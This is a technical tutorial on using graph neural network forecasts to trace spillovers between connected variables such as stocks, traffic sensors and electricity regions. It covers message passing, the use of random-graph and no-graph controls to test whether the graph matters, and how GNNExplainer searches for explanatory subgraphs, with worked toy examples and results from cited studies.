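# Using graph neural network forecasts to trace spillovers between connected variables

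## Background: graph forecasting models and three meanings of influence

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that processes a set of objects and the connections between them. Forecasters use GNNs to predict many related quantities at once, such as the volatility of every stock in an index (how widely its price swings), the traffic speed at every sensor on a road network, or the electricity demand of every region in a country. The model forecasts each quantity from its past values and those of the quantities connected to it. *Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Cini, Marisca et al., 2023) traces the approach back to traffic forecasting and lists later uses in air quality, energy, finance and epidemiology.

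People who run these models often want to know which connected variables mattered for a given forecast. Many then read the answer as a map of how shocks spread, such as from one bank's shares to another's or from one blocked junction to the next. To judge whether that reading is right, they need some knowledge of how the model combines its inputs, and they need to be clear about which of at least three different claims they mean by "influence".

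### Nodes, edges and features

In a forecasting graph, each node stands for one variable and its time series. An edge joins two nodes and lets the forecast for one use information about the other. Node features are the numbers attached to a node, usually the variable's recent values and some facts about the day. Edge features are the numbers attached to an edge.

*Do Better Volatility Forecasts Lead to Better Portfolios?* (Wade, 2026) uses 465 US stocks as nodes. Each node's features include the stock's volatility over the past 5, 10, 21 and 63 trading days, its price momentum and its trading volume. For traffic, *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2017) uses 207 road sensors in Los Angeles County as nodes and gives each edge a weight that shrinks as the road distance between the two sensors grows. For electricity demand, *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs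 in Electricity Load Forecasting* (Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues, 2026) uses the 12 administrative regions of France as nodes, each with half-hourly demand, calendar variables and local weather. An edge can also hold several numbers, as in *SpotV2Net* (Brini and Toscano, 2024), where each pair of stocks has a set of estimates of how unstable their volatilities are and how far those volatilities move together.

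The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from node $j$ to node $i$, or zero if there is no such edge, so the nonzero entries in row $i$ identify the nodes whose data node $i$ can use. Some papers swap rows and columns. The matrix need not be symmetric. For example, Li and colleagues use a directed graph because traffic downstream of a sensor affects its future speed more than traffic upstream does.

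When an analyst explains one forecast, the variable being forecast is the target node, and any connected variable that may influence that forecast is a source node.

### One round of message passing

Message passing is the step in which each node updates its state by combining information from its neighbours. The state $h_i$ of node $i$ is a list of numbers, and at the start it is simply the node's features. The model first computes a message from each neighbour $j$, using $h_j$ and sometimes also $h_i$ and the edge features $e_{ji}$. It then pools the incoming messages with an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum, a mean or a maximum. Finally it computes a new state from the old state and the pooled message. In the notation of Cini and colleagues, one round is

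$$h_i' = \mathrm{Up}\Big(h_i,\ \mathrm{Aggr}_{j \in N(i)}\ \mathrm{Msg}(h_i, h_j, e_{ji})\Big)$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$. Training sets the functions Up and Msg, and every node uses the same ones. A plain GNN therefore has no parameter that belongs to, say, the pair Brittany and Normandy. What distinguishes one pair from another is the states of the two nodes and whatever the graph holds about the edge between them.

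An averaging layer is the simplest version in common use:

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_i + W_2\,\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j\Big)$$

The matrix $W_1$ holds the learned weights for the node itself, $W_2$ holds those for its neighbourhood, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Wade's models use this kind of layer, known as GraphSAGE with mean aggregation. The graph convolutional network is similar, but it includes the node itself in the average and scales each neighbour's contribution according to the number of connections at both ends of the edge.

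A toy model with four nodes and one number per node makes the arithmetic visible. Node 1 is the target node and nodes 2, 3 and 4 are its neighbours. Drop the nonlinearity, set $W_1 = 0.4$ and $W_2 = 0.6$, and the forecast for node 1 is

$$\hat{y}_1 = 0.4\,x_1 + 0.6 \cdot \frac{x_2 + x_3 + x_4}{3}$$

Suppose today's volatilities for four stocks are $x = (1, 2, 2, 5)$, and $\hat{y}_1$ is the forecast of tomorrow's volatility for the first stock. Its neighbours average 3, so $\hat{y}_1 = 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2$.

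An averaging layer treats all neighbours alike. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, replaced the equal shares with weights that the model computes afresh for each input. The layer first gives each edge a score,

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^\top (W h_i \,\|\, W h_j)\big)$$

where $\|$ joins two lists end to end, $a$ and $W$ are learned, and LeakyReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones. (In this formula $e_{ij}$ is a score, not an edge feature.) A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the new state is the weighted sum:

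$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\Big)$$

In the original design, $N(i)$ includes node $i$ itself, so the softmax divides the weight among the node and its neighbours. In this example, the toy model keeps its own-value term and applies attention only to the three neighbours. Scores of 0, 0 and 0.69 for nodes 2, 3 and 4 give softmax weights of about 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. These raise the weighted neighbourhood value from 3 to 3.5 and the forecast from 2.2 to 2.5.

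The denominator sums over the whole neighbourhood, so the weight on one neighbour depends on which others are present. Most attention models also compute several sets of weights in parallel (several "heads"), so an edge usually has more than one weight. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) calls these weights "unreliable" for interpretability, which is a reason for caution in reading them as an explanation of the forecast.

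### More distant nodes, and the past

One round of message passing brings in information only from direct neighbours. Suppose a fifth node connects only to node 4. It cannot affect the forecast for node 1 in a one-layer model, but it can in a two-layer model, because by the time node 1 draws on node 4, the state of node 4 already includes information from node 5. In general, $L$ layers reach nodes at most $L$ steps away. One exception is the layer that Li and colleagues designed, which applies powers of the adjacency matrix and so can reach several steps out on its own.

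The denser the graph, the more of the system each forecast can draw on. Wade joins two stocks when the correlation of their returns over a rolling window is at least 0.30 in absolute value. In a quiet week of January 2018, that rule linked 9% of all pairs and gave the average stock about 43 neighbours out of a possible 464. In the week of 23 March 2020, during the Covid crash, it linked 93% of pairs and gave the average stock about 433 neighbours. Wade's tuned models have three layers, which can carry information across much of the index even in the quiet week. In the crash, the average over a stock's neighbours was close to an average of the whole market, so it was no longer very specific to that stock.

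Adding layers to a standard graph convolutional network also makes the node states drift towards a common value, so forecasters mostly use only a few. Brini and Toscano chose two hidden layers.

The simplest way to give a graph model information about the past is to include lagged values in the node features, as Wade does, or in both node and edge features, as Brini and Toscano do. Cini and colleagues classify more complex designs by the order in which they process time and connections. A time-then-space model first condenses each node's history into one vector, then passes messages between those vectors. A space-then-time model passes messages at every past time step, then runs a sequence model over the results. Time-and-space models interleave the two. For example, Li and colleagues start from a recurrent network, which processes a series step by step while keeping a memory, and replace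 its matrix multiplications with graph operations.

Time-then-space models need the least computation because the amount of message passing does not grow with the length of the history. But each message condenses a neighbour's whole window into a summary without dated values, which makes it harder to determine later when a source node mattered.

### Given, estimated and learned graphs

Some graphs come from outside the time series, such as from a road map, but the modeller still has to choose how to build them. Li and colleagues set the weight between two sensors to $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance by road and $\sigma$ here is the standard deviation of the distances, and set it to zero beyond a threshold. The choice of threshold therefore affects which sensors are connected.

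In electricity demand forecasting, the wiring between regions explains only part of why their demand moves together, as Campagne and colleagues point out, so they had to build candidate graphs. They built one from geographic distance and others from correlations between the demand series, from the precision matrix (which records how two regions relate once the other regions are accounted for), or from how each region's demand responds to temperature. The distance graph keeps 28 of the 132 ordered pairs of regions. Nearly all the data-driven graphs keep all 132 and differ only in their weights, so they are identical for a layer that uses only whether an edge exists. In a benchmark on the same 12 regions, *GraphToolbox* (2026) reports that tuning chose, for one attention model, a graph that connects each region only to itself and so has no connections between regions.

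Finance has no equivalent of a road map, so its graphs are usually estimated before training. Wade built one graph from correlations and another from Granger tests, which check whether the past of one series improves forecasts of another; 13,886 of roughly 216,000 ordered pairs passed. Boetti and Nunes (2026), in *Network Time Series Models for Multivariate Volatility Forecasting*, build graphs of ten stock indices from either Granger tests or the Diebold–Yilmaz connectedness index, the share of one asset's forecast error variance that a fitted statistical model attributes to shocks in another. *Global Stock Market Volatility Forecasting Incorporating Dynamic Graphs and All Trading Days* (2024) also takes its graph from that index before training. Estimated edges change with the sample. One of the Granger graphs in Boetti and Nunes was sparse until the data included March 2020 and much denser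 afterwards. Brini and Toscano use a simpler option, the complete graph, which connects every node to every other. In Boetti and Nunes, whose models are linear relatives of GNNs, the lowest one-day-ahead error on the complete graph (0.433) equalled the lowest on the denser Granger graph.

The remaining option is to learn the graph together with the forecaster. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, give each node two lists of learned numbers, transform them into matrices $M_1$ and $M_2$, and compute

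$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tanh(\alpha (M_1 M_2^\top - M_2 M_1^\top))\big)$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and $\alpha$ is a constant the modeller picks. They then keep only the largest few entries in each row. Training adjusts the graph and the forecaster together to reduce forecast error. Note what the subtraction does: whenever $A_{ij}$ is positive, $A_{ji}$ must be zero. Every learned edge points one way, and it does so because of the formula. Two roads that truly affected each other would still get at most one arrow.

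### Three claims inside one word

Wu and colleagues chose one-way edges because they expect a change at one node to cause a change at another, but the training procedure only selects for edges that help the forecast. "Stock 4 influences stock 1" could therefore mean that a change in stock 4 causes a change in stock 1, or only that data on stock 4 helps forecast stock 1.

Influence can mean that the model relies on node 4 when it forecasts node 1. This is a claim only about the trained function. It is true in the toy model, where lowering $x_4$ from 5 to 2 reduces the forecast from 2.2 to 1.6. It would still be true if someone had picked the weights 0.4 and 0.6 at random and the four stocks were unrelated.

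It can also mean that the past of stock 4 helps to predict stock 1. This is predictive dependence: the past of one variable improves the forecast of another, given the other data in the model. The economist Clive Granger proposed the idea in 1969, and it usually goes by the name of Granger causality. In terms of the variance of the forecast error, node $j$ Granger-causes node $i$ if

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error for } i \mid \text{all pasts}) < \mathrm{Var}(\text{error for } i \mid \text{all pasts except that of } j)$$

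*Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) distinguishes the conditional form of Granger causality, which includes the phrase "given the other data", from a two-variable form that takes into account only the past of $i$ itself. Wade's graph uses the two-variable form. A pair of stocks can pass the two-variable test but fail the conditional one when the model includes a third stock's past.

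The sentence can also mean that a shock to stock 4 changes stock 1, so that stock 1 would have behaved differently without the shock. This is a spillover in the causal sense, and the path the shock takes is called a transmission channel. Many studies use "spillover" for predictive dependence alone, so readers need to check the word's meaning each time it appears.

Electricity demand shows how one variable can help predict another without affecting it. Suppose a cold front crosses France from west to east, raising demand in Brittany in the morning and near the German border by evening. Brittany's past demand may then improve the eastern forecast, and a GNN would do well to use it. But if every household in Brittany switched on an extra heater on a mild day, demand in the east would not rise as a result. The front is a common shock, an outside event that moves several variables and can make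 one look like the cause of another. Adding regional temperatures to the model might also eliminate the predictive gain from Brittany. Traffic is different because a queue behind an accident physically backs up to the next sensor.

Hidden variables can also make an indirect effect look direct. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (2026) describes a chain in which $x_2$ affects $x_4$ through an unmeasured variable, $x_3$. Granger analysis then produces a direct link from $x_2$ to $x_4$, although the real effect is indirect.

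Researchers switch between these meanings, sometimes within a paragraph. Boetti and Nunes introduce Granger causality as a way to help determine "whether a shock in one asset propagates to others", then define it in the next sentence as an improvement in forecasts. Brini and Toscano describe their explanation tool more carefully, as a way to find the nodes and edges that influence the model's predictions.

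Each claim needs different evidence. To test whether the model relies on a source node, the analyst changes or removes that node's input to the trained model and recomputes the forecast. To test predictive dependence, the analyst compares the errors of forecasts made with and without the source node's past, using data kept out of training. To establish a causal spillover, the analyst needs either a shock that struck only the source node or assumptions strong enough to rule out common shocks, because predictive information alone is not enough to infer causal structure, according to *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026).

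## Check first that the forecasts depend on the graph

Any method for ranking edges will produce a ranking, even for a model that could have forecast just as well with no edges. In the toy model above, suppose the four stocks had identical volatility throughout the training data. Then the rule "0.4 times own value plus 0.6 times the neighbours' average" and the rule "repeat own value" give identical forecasts, so their training errors are equal. If training ends at the first rule, an explanation tool will correctly attribute 60% of the forecast to the neighbours. The model does rely on the neighbours, but they add nothing to what the target node's own past already contains, so there is no predictive dependence and the ranking is useless for tracing spillovers.

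Some real series are nearly identical. Maru, Han and Mamidala (2026) found in *How Much Graph Is Too Much?* that a single common component accounts for 93% of the variation in unemployment rates across US states. In data like these, a state's neighbours add little information beyond its own history. So before explaining any edges, the analyst should check that removing the edges makes the forecasts worse.

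### The versions to train

The check consists of training the forecaster in four versions, on the same data and with the same tuning effort:

1. A model that sees only each node's own past, plus whatever calendar or weather inputs the graph model receives.
2. The full graph model with every edge between nodes removed.
3. The full graph model with a random graph that has as many edges as the proposed one.
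4. The full graph model with the proposed graph.

Each version needs several runs from different random seeds, which set the model's starting weights. Errors vary from run to run, so a difference between versions means little if it is smaller than that variation.

The model should be retrained each time, because cutting the edges of a trained model shows only whether that model relies on them. In the toy example it does, and its forecast drops to 0.4 times the right value when the neighbours' term is removed. Only a retrained model can show that the node's own past would have been enough.

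The first two versions can give different results. A GNN's nodes share weights, so it learns from all the series at once, and for that reason alone it can forecast better than separate models for each node. The protocol of Campagne and colleagues therefore separates this benefit from the benefit of using data from neighbouring nodes.

The random graph tests more narrowly whether it matters which variables are connected. If the model forecasts as well with a random graph as with the proposed one, its gains may come from a rough average of the whole system, or just from the extra layers. In that case, forecast accuracy does not support an explanation that singles out particular edges.

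A good random graph differs from the proposed one only in which nodes it joins. Campagne and colleagues swap the ends of two edges at a time, so that every node keeps its number of connections, and they leave the features, starting weights and training budget unchanged. Some pairs of mutual neighbours appeared twice in their original graph (18% of the entries in one dataset), so they removed the duplicates before comparing it with the rewired graph.

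### Learned graphs that the forecasts hardly need

Zügner, Aubet and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this kind on models that learn their own graph, in *A Study of Joint Graph Inference and Forecasting*. They replaced the learned graph with a random graph, no graph, or the true graph where they had one, and averaged five runs of each. The models included MTGNN, GTS and GDN. MTGNN is the model by Wu and colleagues whose formula makes every edge point one way. GTS computes the probability of each edge from the full training history of the two series it connects. GDN learns a list of numbers for each node and links nodes whose lists are similar.

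The table gives their results for forecasting speed an hour ahead on METR-LA, the Los Angeles traffic data introduced above. The first three columns of numbers show the change in error relative to the model with its learned graph. The last two show how strongly the learned edge scores correlated between runs and with the road graph.

| Model | Random graph | No graph | Road graph | Correlation between runs | Correlation with road graph |
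|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTGNN | −0.03% | +0.61% | −9.85% | −0.001 | −0.015 |
| GTS | +4.10% | +22.20% | +3.27% | 0.264 | −0.046 |
| GDN | +3.68% | not reported | +4.87% | 0.356 | 0.212 |

MTGNN forecast about equally well with its learned graph, a random graph and no graph. Its learned edges also had nothing in common from one run to the next. Zügner and colleagues suspect that the training signal barely reaches the numbers that define the graph, partly because the model keeps only the largest few scores for each node. If so, the learned edges mostly reflect the random starting values and are not a reliable map of Los Angeles traffic. The model's forecasts improved by almost 10% when it was given the road graph, so the connections were useful but the model had failed to find them.

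GTS needs a graph, since its error rose by 22% without one, but a random graph removed most of that increase. One likely reason is that the random graphs gave each sensor about 30 neighbours and the GTS layer reaches two steps out, so almost every sensor could still use data from almost every other.

Zügner and colleagues generated one artificial dataset by spreading signals over a known graph, so the connections mattered. Removing the graph from GTS raised its error by 92%, but replacing it with a random graph that had roughly twice as many edges raised the error by only 7%. A small increase in error with a dense random graph is therefore weak evidence that the real connections are irrelevant, which is another reason to match the random graph's density to that of the proposed graph.

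Agreement between runs is also worth checking, but it doesn't show that the learned graph is correct. On the same artificial data, a fourth model, NRI, produced edge scores that correlated at 0.85 between runs but only 0.02 with the true graph. Training can also build in agreement with the road graph. On METR-LA, rewarding GTS for resembling that graph raised the correlation from −0.046 to 0.523.

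Learned graphs still vary considerably between runs in more recent work from neighbouring fields. *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025) used 20 seeds to train a model of how people choose their means of travel. It measured the overlap between two graphs as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. On a scale where 0% is the overlap between random graphs and 100% is the overlap between identical ones, the average was only 12.7%. In *Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting* (2026), runs with different seeds also produced largely different edges, although an edge that recurred usually kept its sign. An analyst with a learned graph could reasonably consider only the edges that recur, bearing in mind the example of NRI.

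### Electricity, unemployment and stock markets

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have extended these comparisons to graphs that modellers build before training. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks in short-term load forecasting* (Nguyen, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci, 2025) forecasts the electricity use of 228 London households a day ahead, with five runs per model. In the last test period, a recurrent network that was given only each household's own past data had a mean absolute error of 153.1 watt-hours. Adding graph operations to the same kind of network lowered the error to 149.0, an improvement of under 3%.

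The choice of graph hardly affected the errors. In the best of these models, four different measures of similarity between households gave errors between 149.0 and 149.6. A model that connected every household to every other and weighted the links by attention had a lower error, 146.9. So there is some evidence that other households' data helps, but very little that a particular set of links does. The models also received no weather data, so other households' data may have helped simply by reflecting the weather, which would then be a common shock.

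The choice of baseline also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues added up the household forecasts to get total demand, every neural model, with or without a graph, was less accurate than repeating the value from the same time the day before. In the last test period, repeating that value gave an error of 5.97 kilowatt-hours, compared with 13.16 for the best graph model.

Maru and colleagues come closest to using the full set of controls. They forecast monthly unemployment in 50 states and the District of Columbia, traffic speed on METR-LA, and hourly demand in 52 US electricity balancing areas. They trained every model to predict the change from each node's last value, so that a model wouldn't score well just by spreading a level that all nodes share. The table shows total absolute error as a percentage of the total observed value, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

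| Graph | Unemployment | Traffic speed | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (own past only) | 1.63 ± 0.40 | 7.74 ± 0.22 | 6.18 ± 0.08 |
| State borders, roads or grid ties | 1.36 ± 0.17 | 7.64 ± 0.14 | 5.27 ± 0.07 |
| Random, same number of neighbours | 1.27 ± 0.03 | 7.81 ± 0.05 | 5.31 ± 0.06 |
| Rewired at the same density | 1.26 ± 0.02 | 7.56 ± 0.09 | 5.36 ± 0.09 |
| Residual correlations | 1.23 ± 0.09 | 6.87 ± 0.16 | 5.00 ± 0.04 |

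On unemployment, random neighbours did at least as well as bordering states. On electricity, the grid graph cut the error from 6.18 to 5.27, well beyond the variation between seeds, but a random graph cut it to 5.31, which is about 95% of the same gain. Without the random graph for comparison, a reader could take the grid's gain as evidence that demand spills over along power lines. Some of the gain may come from the graph models' extra layer and gate, which the plain recurrent network lacks, rather than from other nodes. Testing the second version in the list above, which has the same layers but no edges, would help to separate these two sources.

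Maru and colleagues built the graph in the last row by taking the change in each series, subtracting the average change across all nodes at that moment, and linking each node to the five whose remainders correlated most strongly with its own. On traffic, this graph clearly beat both the random graphs and the road graph, so the traffic forecasts do depend on which nodes are connected. However, the correlations used to build the graph have no direction and do not identify causes.

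A poor result with a graph can also come from how the model uses it. With the same grid graph, Maru and colleagues got errors above 9% from four designs that mixed in the neighbours without a separate gate, compared with 6.18% from a model with no graph. It would have been wrong to infer from those four designs that neighbours contain no useful information.

Graphs in finance are usually estimates, so another check is whether updating them improves the forecasts. Kumar, Umeorah and Alochukwu (2026), in *Regime-Dependent Graph Neural Networks for Enhanced Volatility Prediction in Financial Markets*, forecast the volatility of eight stock indices using a graph from the Diebold–Yilmaz index. They compared a graph fixed before the test period with one re-estimated at each monthly forecast date. The mean absolute error for next-day forecasts was 0.02239 with the fixed graph and 0.02240 with the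 re-estimated one.

The $R^2$ was about −5.7 for both versions, so their squared errors were nearly seven times those of a constant forecast equal to the test-period average. Forecasts this inaccurate can't show which graph is better or whether the network of spillovers is stable. In the study's main comparison, the graph model beat a recurrent network without a graph on all eight indices. But Kumar and colleagues estimated the test graph from the whole test period, 2018 to 2022, so a forecast for early 2018 used a graph that already reflected the Covid crash. A fair control has to use a graph estimated only from data available by the forecast date.

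### Where the real graph helps

A graph also appears to add more when the model without one is weak. *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models* (Martin, Heilig and colleagues, 2026) fitted carefully tuned linear models to each node separately on nine standard datasets. On weekly chickenpox cases, the best graph model in the main comparison had a mean squared error of 0.779 when used alone. A linear model had a lower error of 0.728, though it included terms for the yearly cycle that the graph model lacked. Outside traffic datasets, the paper puts the typical improvement from graph models at about 5%.

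On the six traffic datasets, by contrast, the linear models trailed the graph models by 15 to 35%. Some of that gap reflects the limits of linear models. STID, a neural network that passes no messages but has learned labels for each sensor and time of day, comes much closer to the graph models. On PEMS04, a traffic flow dataset, its error was 18.35 against 18.32 for the best graph model. On METR-LA it was 3.12 against 2.88, a gap of about 8%, so there is still evidence that the graph helps on that dataset, even compared with a strong model that passes no messages.

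Other traffic studies found similar results with weaker controls. In *Towards Scalable and Structured Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (2025), removing the attention between nearby sensors worsened forecasts by up to 13.3%, 11.2% and 19.1% on three error measures. This shows that the component matters, but the comparison does not include a random set of neighbours. *T-Graphormer* (2025) reports that performance on METR-LA fell by 5% when the model lost the distances between sensors, and by 9% when it lost the number of connections each sensor has. The larger loss is surprising, because a sensor's number of connections contains no information about its neighbours' traffic. The model may partly use this number to tell sensors apart, which is another reason to preserve each node's number of connections when randomising a graph.

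Pillai (2025) used such a random graph in *Graph-Augmented LSTM for Forecasting Sparse Anomalies in Graph-Structured Time Series*. The task was to detect artificial drops in speed, inserted into the METR-LA data, from unusually large forecast errors. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of drops detected, was 0.85 with the road graph, 0.80 with no graph and 0.77 with a random graph. One would hope to see this pattern before explaining edges, but Pillai does not report how much the scores vary between seeds, so it is hard to say how reliable these gaps are.

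Using the real graph can also make predictions worse. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026), a model for detecting Bitcoin fraud scored an F1 of 0.290 with the real transactions as edges, 0.316 with no edges and 0.380 with shuffled edges. Fraudulent accounts mostly trade with honest ones, so averaging over real neighbours made them look honest.

### A gate that follows the traffic

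Retraining is slow, so it would be convenient to measure the graph's importance by inspecting a single trained model. *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models* (Li, Chen and Jin, 2026) tests how far this works. The study uses a year of data from 498 sensors on England's trunk roads to forecast traffic volume and speed 30 minutes ahead. Its model has an encoder that condenses the past six hours and a decoder that produces the forecast, each with one graph attention layer.

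They added a gate to both layers. In simplified notation, the new state of sensor $i$ is

$$h_i' = (1-\rho_i)\,h_i + \rho_i\,\tilde{h}_i$$

where $\tilde{h}_i$ is the attention-weighted combination of its neighbours' states and $\rho_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes afresh for every sensor and time step. A gate of 0.4 means that 40% of the new state comes from the neighbours.

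At four times of day on a Monday and a Sunday, the gate's rank correlation with the flow at each sensor was between 0.46 and 0.86, while its correlation with distance from London never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. The gate was also higher in Monday's morning peak than at the same time on Sunday, and almost the same on both days in the middle of the night. This fits the idea that busy roads depend more on the roads next to them. But the model computes the gate partly from the sensor's own recent volume, so, as Li, Chen and Jin acknowledge, the gate could follow the flow for that reason alone.

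They then added a penalty to the training objective that pushes the gates towards zero. As the penalty grew, the encoder's gate closed first. Its average had fallen from 0.386 to 0.004 when the decoder's was still 0.089. This suggests that the decoder's graph layer may matter more. To test this, they removed each layer and retrained. The table shows the mean absolute error for volume, in vehicles per hour, for three time step lengths. The last column uses a gate with a different formula, which can close completely.

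| Graph layers kept | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | 30 min, other gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 113.1 | 124.3 | 141.7 | 116.0 |
| Decoder only | 118.3 | 118.3 | 136.1 | 119.9 |
| Encoder only | 110.3 | 117.8 | 131.8 | 120.5 |
| Neither | 117.5 | 127.8 | 137.4 | 127.8 |

At 30 minutes, removing the encoder's layer gave an error of 118.3 and removing the decoder's gave 117.8. That difference is far too small to rank them. Li, Chen and Jin trained each version from only one seed, and the error typically varied by about 4 vehicles per hour over the last few checkpoints of a single run. The removal results therefore don't support the order in which the gates closed. The penalty probably influenced that order, because it covers twelve encoder gate values for every one in the decoder and so pushes much harder on the encoder.

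The 30-minute results suggest that the two layers can stand in for each other, since the model did well with either one alone and worse with neither. This evidence is not very strong, because at 15 minutes keeping only the decoder's layer was no better than having no graph, and with the other gate formula keeping both layers was best at 30 minutes. The gap between keeping both layers and keeping neither is 3.5 vehicles per hour, which is within the noise.

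Closing the gates also had a different effect from removing the layers. Under a stronger penalty, both gates averaged below 0.01, so the model used almost no information from neighbouring sensors. Its error was still lower than that of the model retrained without either layer (118.3 against 127.8). Li, Chen and Jin explain that the graph layers had already shaped the rest of the network before the gates closed. If so, some of the benefit of a graph layer may come from its effect on training rather than from the neighbours' traffic at the time of the forecast. Retraining with a random road graph would help to settle this.

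The gate therefore indicates where and when this model uses neighbouring sensors, but not which layer the forecasts need. The same limit applies to attention weights and any other number taken from a single trained model. These numbers can show that a component is inactive, but not whether a component is unnecessary or does work that another component would take over if it were removed.

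## Find the subgraph behind one node's forecast

If the checks above show that the forecasts depend on which nodes the graph connects, the analyst can ask which connections matter for one forecast, such as tomorrow's volatility for a single stock. A common answer is a subgraph explanation, which is a small set of nodes and edges that together account for the forecast. The nodes and edges have to be chosen jointly because neighbours can offset or duplicate one another.

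### Trying every subset

The toy model is small enough to search by hand. Its full forecast is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 3 = 2.2$, where 3 is the average of the values at nodes 2, 3 and 4 (2, 2 and 5). The table shows the forecast when the analyst keeps only some of the neighbours and averages only those.

| Neighbours kept | Their average | Forecast | Gap from 2.2 | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
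| None | – | 0.4 | −1.8 | 3.24 |
| {2} or {3} | 2 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 0.36 |
| {4} | 5 | 3.4 | +1.2 | 1.44 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 0.36 |
| {2, 4} or {3, 4} | 3.5 | 2.5 | +0.3 | 0.09 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 3 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |

The best single neighbour to keep is node 2 or node 3, because their value of 2 is closer than node 4's value of 5 to the full average of 3. Node 4 is the worst choice, even though removing it from the full set moves the forecast further (to 1.6) than removing either of the others (to 2.5). So a subgraph can reproduce a forecast without containing the neighbour whose removal would change it most. The result also depends on how the software removes neighbours. If it sets a removed neighbour's message to zero but still divides by three, node 4 becomes the best single neighbour.

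The pairs {2, 4} and {3, 4} tie for best. Nothing in the model or the data favours one over the other, so a method that returns a single pair has to pick arbitrarily. Real stocks are rarely identical, but two banks with similar volatility create nearly the same problem. An explanation that includes one bank and leaves out the other is not evidence that the omitted bank matters less.

Trying every subset quickly becomes impossible. Even in Wade's quiet-week graph, the 43 or so neighbours of an average stock can form about 8.8 trillion subsets, without counting edges further away.

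### How GNNExplainer searches

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) replaced this search with gradient descent. The method holds a trained model fixed and looks for a small part of the graph that preserves one prediction.

The search starts from the target node's computation graph, which contains every node and edge whose information can reach the target through the model's layers. Edges outside this graph cannot affect the prediction, so the search ignores them.

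The next step is to define a good subgraph. Ying and colleagues designed the method mainly for classification, where the model gives a probability for each class. They look for the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\ MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the class. The first term is the same for every subgraph, so the method minimises the second, subject to a limit on the subgraph's size. This means looking for a few edges that are enough to make the model confident. However, a subgraph that made the model confident of a different class would also score well under this formula. In practice, Ying and colleagues avoid this by minimising cross-entropy instead, which favours subgraphs that give a high probability to the class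 being explained.

There are still too many subgraphs to compare, so the method relaxes the problem. Instead of keeping or dropping each edge, it gives the edge a mask value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the adjacency matrix by these values:

$$A_c \odot \sigma(M)$$

The matrix $A_c$ describes the computation graph, and $M$ holds one adjustable number per edge. Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

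The justification for this step is incomplete. Ying and colleagues interpret each mask value as the probability that the edge is present, independently of the others. They want to minimise the average entropy over random subgraphs drawn with these probabilities, but they compute the entropy on a single graph whose edge weights equal the probabilities. Jensen's inequality relates the two quantities if entropy is a convex function of the edge weights. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it is not convex for neural networks, and rely on their finding that the method often reaches good explanations anyway. Even if entropy were convex, the quantity they compute would be a lower bound on the average entropy, rather than the upper bound the paper describes, so a low value would not guarantee that the average entropy is low.

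In the toy model, a mask can reproduce the forecast exactly even though neither of the subgraphs it represents does. Suppose nodes 2, 3 and 4 have mask values of 1, 0 and 0.5, rescaled to sum to 1. The weighted average is $(1 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 5)/1.5 = 3$, so the masked forecast is exactly 2.2. But if node 4 is present half the time, the random subgraphs are {2} and {2, 4}, with forecasts of 1.6 and 2.5.

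Gradient descent then adjusts $M$ to reduce the loss plus two penalties. One penalty grows with the sum of the mask values and favours small subgraphs. The other is the entropy of each mask value $m$, $-m\log m-(1-m)\log(1-m)$, which is largest at 0.5 and so pushes values towards 0 or 1. This is a different entropy from the one that measures the model's uncertainty. Because the problem is not convex, gradient descent can stop at a local minimum that depends on where it started.

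Software usually starts from random values. *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer*, from the GNN library PyTorch Geometric, draws the initial entries of $M$ at random around zero, so the mask values begin near 0.5. In the toy model, the masks (0, 1, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0.5) fit equally well, so small differences in the starting values could determine which one the method returns. It is therefore sensible to run the method many times and report how often each edge is selected.

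The last step is to turn the mask into a subgraph by removing edges with low values. No theory gives the right cut-off. With the mask (1, 0, 0.5), a cut-off just below 0.5 keeps {2, 4} and gives a forecast of 2.5, while a cut-off just above 0.5 keeps only {2} and gives 1.6. In their tests on artificial graphs, Ying and colleagues set the limit on the subgraph's size to the size of the correct answer. On real data they used 10. A forecaster doesn't know the correct size, and so should check whether the main conclusions hold at several sizes.

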